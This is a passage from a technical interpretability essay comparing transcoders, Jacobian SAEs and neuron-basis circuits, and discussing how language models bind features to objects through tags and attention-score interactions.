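A sparse description may predict a model's outputs well without describing how the model computes them. In an informal note, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where different algorithms produce the same ordered list. A transcoder could likewise match an MLP's outputs while using a different mechanism. Olah suggests that matching the transcoder's Jacobian to the MLP's might help.

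*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that the transcoder's Jacobian matches the MLP's poorly in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, whereas 1 would mean identical slopes up to a common factor. At 0.3, even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 9% of the sum of the MLP's squared slopes.

Nearly all of the match came from "neuron features", the paper's term for transcoder features that read and write almost the same directions as a single neuron in the original MLP. These features alone reached the same similarity of about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In late layers, the most active neurons alone matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did.

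The neuron features were also more reproducible. Two transcoders with 32,000 features, trained from different random starting points, shared about 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Two transcoders with a million features shared only about 22,000. If a feature disappears when the dictionary is trained again, its connections are unlikely to be part of the model's computation.

The other features may still be useful. Many respond to specific two-word phrases that no single neuron detects cleanly. They also improve reconstruction, although the most active neurons gave better predictions after a small learned correction. The comparison uses only first derivatives, so it doesn't test whether the transcoder responds correctly to large changes.

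A JSAE can't have quite the same mismatch, because the real MLP stays between its two dictionaries and supplies the slopes. But the features those slopes connect still come from dictionary training and may vary between runs.

### Sparsity without a learned dictionary

Neurons are a useful comparison because nobody chose them to make an analysis look sparse. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked the neurons by importance, kept the highest-ranked and set the others to their average values.

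About 200 MLP neurons were enough to nearly reproduce the full model's preference between the two verb forms. Replacing those neurons' activations with their averages removed nearly all of it. So the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features.

Earlier work had concluded that neurons give much larger circuits than SAEs do. Measuring the neurons' activations instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output vector made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as linear around the current input, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. The model was the same throughout, so the earlier conclusion about neurons was partly a result of how people had measured them.

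This is some of the best evidence that sparsity doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. But Arora and colleagues measured a different kind of sparsity. They counted the neurons needed for one narrow task, while a JSAE is meant to have few connections between features on any text. A small set of neurons could still have dense connections, and these results don't rule out circuits like Newgas's, which spread each AND over every neuron.

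The sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders are sparse in another way, because their switches remove unused connections from the forward pass. Changing the scale can't turn an open connection into a closed one, and no long tail of weak connections remains between the features. But the switches don't restrict the direct, dense contribution that every later feature receives from the model's initial activations, so a feature with 100 listed connections can depend on more than those 100 inputs.

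Exact sparsity also makes faithfulness harder to achieve. According to the post, the sparse version is almost a separate model, which could reproduce the original activations in a completely different way. To discourage this, training also runs the same dictionaries on the original activations without the switches, and penalizes differences between the two versions.

### Merging two features into one

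A Jacobian penalty could also produce sparse connections by changing the input features. The input dictionary could merge a river feature and a bank feature into one, as it could under a Hessian penalty, and computing "riverbank" would then look like copying.

The L1 penalty pushes training toward merging the river and bank features. Suppose their directions are perpendicular with length 1, and both features have strength 1. Farnik and colleagues keep every decoder direction at length 1, so a merged feature halfway between the two needs a strength of √2 to rebuild the same activation. If the MLP computes the AND as 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5), each original feature has a slope of 2, and together they add 4 to the sum of slopes in the penalty. The merged feature has a single slope of 4/√2, or about 2.83, so the sum falls by 29%.

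The same saving applies to plain addition, where slopes of 1 and 1 become a single slope of 1.41. It applies even when the two inputs affect different outputs, where slopes of 1 and 1 become two slopes of about 0.71 and the number of connections stays the same. So merging features can lower the penalty even if they have nothing in common except that they tend to appear together.

Other parts of the training work against merging. TopK would fill the vacant place with another feature, whose slopes would add to the penalty. The dictionary would still need separate river and bank features for other tokens, and a merged feature rebuilds the activation accurately only if the two strengths have a fixed ratio. We therefore expect merging mainly for common pairs whose strengths keep a nearly constant ratio. We infer this from the loss function, and Farnik and colleagues didn't test for it.

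Their strongest connections are compatible with merging. In four of the five pairs they show, the input and output features have nearly the same meaning. One pair responds to the prefix "non-", another to parts of German names and another to food service. For "non-", multiplying the slope of 0.25 by the input strength of about 17 accounts for the entire output of about 4. But genuine copying would look the same, and a list of the largest slopes tends to over-represent features that an MLP copies.

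A related problem occurs in cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small network of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers. A JSAE covers only one MLP, so it can't skip layers this way, but the experiment shows that training for a simple description can hide intermediate steps. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence of a similar problem in circuits extracted from transformers with sparse weights.

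### Experiments that could settle the question

The comparison with random networks needs a fairer control. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would destroy what the network had learned while keeping the sizes of its weights. Researchers could then adjust λ until the JSAEs reconstructed both networks' activations equally well, and compare the Jacobians using kurtosis or slopes rescaled by feature strength. If the trained network still had a clearly sparser Jacobian, shrinking would not plausibly explain the difference.

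Another control would keep the trained network and randomize part of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, either freezing the encoder or decoder at random values or limiting how much the decoder could change. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, but had a significant advantage in only 20 of 30 tests of editing the model's behaviour. With only three training runs per method, the tests could easily have missed small differences. If a JSAE with a frozen random input dictionary had a Jacobian almost as sparse as that of a fully trained JSAE, sparse connections would be weak evidence that the trained JSAE had found the right input features.

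The connections also need to be tested by removing them in a real language model. *SCALAR*'s procedure could do this for the Pythia JSAEs, with the area computed only over circuits small enough to read. Training each JSAE several times would show whether the same connections appear in every run.

Merging is easiest to test in a network with planted conjunctions, where the researcher knows the true input features. One could train JSAEs on it with increasing values of λ and check which features they learn. If "river" and "bank" remained separate and both kept their connections to "riverbank", the JSAEs would have recovered the true input features. If a "river and bank" feature replaced them as λ increased, the Jacobian would have become sparser because the conjunction had moved into the dictionary.

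## Whether a conjunction of features amounts to binding

Even if an MLP computes the AND of a red feature and a square feature, the two properties may belong to different objects. Huang and colleagues measure binding by describing a scene with two lists. The feature code records which features are present anywhere in the scene, and the object code records which objects are present. Binding information is the information an activation vector carries about the object code minus the information it carries about the feature code. The subtraction separates binding from knowledge of which features are present.

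### Two scenes with the same features

A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same four features as a scene with a red circle and a blue square. If a network adds the four feature directions into one vector, both scenes give red + blue + square + circle. Everything computed from that vector is the same for both scenes, including every output, Jacobian and Hessian, so neither more layers nor a better way of measuring derivatives would help distinguish them. If the two scenes are equally likely, the vector lacks the one bit of information that a code recording which color goes with which shape would contain.

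Multiplying red by square after the addition doesn't help either. Let red₁ be 1 if the first object is red and 0 otherwise, and so on. The product of the summed features is

(red₁ + red₂)(square₁ + square₂) = red₁·square₁ + red₂·square₂ + red₁·square₂ + red₂·square₁

The first two terms detect a red square, and the last two combine the colour of one object with the shape of the other. One of the first two terms is 1 in the first scene, and one of the last two is 1 in the second, so the product is 1 in both.

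The network can avoid the unwanted terms by multiplying within each object before adding the objects together. It can also tag each feature with its object, but it matters how the tag is attached. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed attaching it by multiplication. His tensor product f ⊗ r contains the product of each entry of the "filler" f with each entry of the "role" r. The table compares this with simpler schemes, where t₁ and t₂ are the tags of the two objects.

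| How the scene becomes one vector | Red square, blue circle | Red circle, blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Add the features | red + blue + square + circle | the same |
| Add the features and their tags | red + blue + square + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂ | the same |
| Multiply colour by shape in each object, then add | red⊗square + blue⊗circle | red⊗circle + blue⊗square |
| Multiply each feature by its tag, then add | (red + square)⊗t₁ + (blue + circle)⊗t₂ | (red + circle)⊗t₁ + (blue + square)⊗t₂ |

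To recover the first object's features, the network has to undo the multiplication. Smolensky proves that exact recovery is possible if the tags are linearly independent. Suppose t₁ = (1, 0) and t₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The vector u = (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with t₁ and 0 with t₂, so reading along u in the last row returns red + square for the first scene. Reading along t₁ is simpler but returns (red + square) + 0.6(blue + circle).

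If the tags are random unit vectors, this interference shrinks as their dimension grows. By Smolensky's formula, it averages about 0.025 per additional object for 1,000-dimensional tags, so roughly 40 objects fit before the total interference could be as large as the correct answer. He calls this estimate very conservative because interference from different objects partly cancels.

The tags also have to show which features belong together. In Smolensky's example, storing the letter pairs "ab" and "cd" together, with "first letter" and "second letter" as the roles, gives the same result as storing "ad" and "cb". Similarly, tagging red as a colour and square as a shape would leave the two scenes identical, because both contain the same colours and shapes. Smolensky's alternative is to use a letter's neighbour as its role. This corresponds to the third row of the table, where each shape acts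 as the tag for a colour.

### Why attention has to come first

A transformer gives each token its own vector, so it doesn't have to put a whole scene into one. In "a red square and a blue circle", the vector for "square" starts out with no information about colour. The MLP processes each position separately, so it can combine red with square only after attention has copied red to that position. If attention copies red but not blue, an AND in the MLP correctly detects a red square. If attention copies both colours, the same AND also responds to a blue square next to a red circle.

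A Jacobian SAE covers only an MLP, so it could find the AND but not determine which colour the attention mechanism had brought in. The same is true of a Hessian between the features on either side of an MLP.

Pooling can lose much of the binding information in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Huang and colleagues used probes, small models trained to read information from activations, and found that the single token summarising the image contained less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch tokens contained nearly all of it. The binding information in the summary token was mostly in quadratic form, so a probe needed products of coordinates to read it. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) also uses a quadratic probe, applied to pairs of patches. It treats each patch's vector as a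 feature part plus a binding part that indicates which other patches belong to the same object.

### Attention scores as products of features

An attention head decides where to copy information from by computing a score for each pair of tokens. The receiving token supplies a query vector and the other token supplies a key vector, and the score is their dot product. If we replace both activations with their SAE reconstructions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes it as

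s = Σ_i Σ_j z_i · z′_j · (q_i·k_j)/√d + bias terms

Here z_i is the strength of feature i at the receiving token, and z′_j is the strength of feature j at the other token. The vectors q_i and k_j are what the head makes of the two feature directions, and d is their length as lists of numbers. Differentiating with respect to both strengths gives

∂²s/∂z_i∂z′_j = (q_i·k_j)/√d

So a Hessian for attention scores needs no smoothing or path. The weights fix its entries, as in a bilinear MLP, but each entry links features at two different positions. Two features of the same query have a mixed derivative of zero, as long as the token isn't attending to itself. The normalization before attention makes the formula approximate. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so the coefficients depend on the distance between the tokens.

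*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used this kind of decomposition on a transformer trained on the board game Othello. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their earlier circuit diagrams used transcoders and treated attention patterns as given, so they often left out the most important step. For example, when the model completed "Aunt" with "Sally", the diagram showed that it had copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why it had attended to that name.

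One of their examples is a simple case of binding. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model has to connect the letter B with the year 1945. Kamath and colleagues propose that attention first copies the letter B to the tokens of 1945, where a "correct answer" feature is also active. Heads at the end of the prompt then attend to the position with that feature and copy the letter from it. They tested this by weakening the feature at option B and adding it at A or C, which changed the model's answer. No explicit tag is necessary here, because the letter and the "correct answer" feature are at the same position.

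Other projects decompose attention differently. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns feature pairs into readable rules about which earlier tokens raise or lower an output feature. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key weights into simple components and measures how strongly pairs of components interact, in general and on a particular input.

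How much information a head copies from a token depends on that token's score and on the other tokens' scores, because softmax converts them all into weights that add up to 1. Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find the important competing tokens. Softmax also makes local derivatives misleading. If a token's weight is A, the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's score is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 at A = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at A = 0.99. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the right token can therefore appear almost insensitive to the features that produced that weight.

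### How language models keep track of pairs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) presents evidence that language models use tags. In the main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and has to name the city where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds one "binding ID" vector to the activations for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand. Adding tags is enough here because the words have separate activation vectors, and it fails in the table above only because everything ends up in one vector.

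They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags inside LLaMA-30b without changing the text. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, judged against the original sentences.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
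| The people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging either pair of tags reversed the answers, and exchanging both restored them. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. For the first person, the joint effect of the two exchanges is 0.97 − 0.00 − 0.00 + 0.99 = 1.96. An AND would give 1, while a perfect test of whether two tags match would give 2. The interaction that matters most for binding may therefore be between two tags rather than between the features for Alice and France.

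Tags estimated from sentences about coloured shapes also worked on the capitals task with three people, giving 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and about 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they studied, but they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

Later work supports the idea of tags but shows that they are only part of the explanation. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups. They distinguish three ways to find what Ann loves in a list of people and foods. A positional mechanism uses the position of Ann's group, such as second in the list. A lexical mechanism finds the food next to "Ann", and a reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the food itself.

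Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated these mechanisms by copying the last token's activation from one prompt into another that paired the same names and foods differently. In one example, the positional mechanism would then give "jam", the lexical one "ale" and the reflexive one "pie". The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle it was imprecise and accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour.

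For Gemma 2 2B on one task, all three mechanisms combined matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A sharp positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess. Part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 comes from assuming that the positional mechanism is sharp, since one allowed to blur scored between 0.69 and 0.84 by itself.

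Feng and Steinhardt had speculated that attention heads compare the tags. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, tested something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Their prompts put nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held a given object. To isolate the role of order, they compared how queries and keys vary together when the order matches and when it doesn't. The difference occupied two or three dimensions of a head's queries and keys, while the object's identity occupied nine or ten. Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it.

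This is the most direct evidence that attention heads bind by multiplying features at different positions. But the researcher must know what to look for, and the method leaves part of each score unexplained.

Objects usually have several properties, so a single tag per object may not be enough. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which each person has, for example, a birthplace and a current home. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activations for the cities formed a grid, with the person's number along one direction and the relation's number along the other. When Dai and colleagues shifted the relation number in the question's example, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer for the next relation rose. Moving activations in random directions had little effect on accuracy.

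### Tags as dictionary features

None of these binding experiments used an SAE. A tag may be hard to recognise as a dictionary feature, because researchers usually interpret a feature by looking for what its examples have in common. The examples of a tag for "the first object" could include squares, people and countries.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be a similar case in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the features that are active on more than 10% of tokens come in pairs with opposite directions. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The active member often switched when the main topic changed, as if the pair indicated which of two topics was current.

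They then steered the model towards one member of a pair and asked a second language model which member's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the second model labelled the answer unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. The features' effects therefore depended heavily on context. Sun and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove a binding mechanism, since the features could also represent general properties that are hard to describe. The experiment didn't test whether the features connect particular properties to particular entities.

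Feature pairs might be a poor unit for this kind of computation even if SAEs capture tags. Feng and Steinhardt found that mixtures of two binding IDs often work as new IDs, which suggests a continuous space of tags with no natural list of features. A dictionary could split such a space into many overlapping features, and one simple comparison of tags would then appear in the Hessian as many moderate entries.

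### Conjunctions that need no tag

Many useful conjunctions don't involve competing objects. In the negation circuit of Pearce and colleagues, "not" reverses the expected sentiment of the next word. The star × coffee term in PolySAE helps describe the activation for "Starbucks". Both combine parts of a phrase into a new meaning without having to record which of several entities has which property. Requiring tags in these cases would therefore reject good explanations.

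Koromilas and colleagues connect their method to Smolensky's tensor products and argue that a linear decoder can't distinguish a composition such as "Starbucks" from the mere co-occurrence of star and coffee. But their product term can't distinguish them either if the two features have the same strengths in both cases, because it depends only on those strengths. The product term works for "Starbucks" because both features are active on the same token. If a film star orders a coffee, the two features are usually active on different tokens.

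The same pair of features can require binding in one sentence and not in another. "Not" and "good" are enough to interpret "not good". However, "not good but cheap" and "not cheap but good" contain the same three features, so a vector that only adds them up can't represent which quality is negated. Binding is needed when pairing the same features differently would change the meaning. The model then has to keep track of which features are paired, through separate positions, tags or products formed before pooling.

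### A test for binding

A feature Hessian could detect real binding if it treated features at different positions as separate inputs. Suppose a model reads "There is a square and a circle. The first is red and the second is blue" and then answers whether there is a red square. The matching prompt swaps "red" and "blue". No colour is next to a shape, so a feature for the phrase "red square" can't solve the task. Each prompt also needs a version with "square" and "circle" swapped, so that the order of the colours doesn't reveal the answer.

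Let f be the model's preference for "yes", scaled so that a confident "yes" is 1 and a confident "no" is 0. The researcher removes the red feature, the square feature or both from the description, including any copies at later tokens, but leaves the question unchanged. Two idealised models would give these results:

| Model and scene | f(both) | f(red only) | f(square only) | f(neither) | Joint effect |
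|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds properties; red square, blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Binds properties; red circle, blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detects co-presence; red square, blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Detects co-presence; red circle, blue square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A Hessian computed only at the original activations could miss these joint effects, because a head that attends almost entirely to one token has very small derivatives. To capture the effects, one has to integrate the mixed derivative as both features go from absent to present.

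The second half of the experiment would keep the text the same and swap the colours' tags inside the model, as Feng and Steinhardt did with countries. The joint effect for the binding model should then fall from 1 to 0 in the first scene and rise from 0 to 1 in the second. Swapping the shapes' tags as well should reverse both changes, while random vectors of the same size should have no effect. The tags should be estimated on one set of colours and shapes and tested on another, much as *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does with binding IDs, using half of its entities for each step. If the joint effect of red and square stayed at 1 through all these swaps, the Hessian would have detected a conjunction but not a binding.
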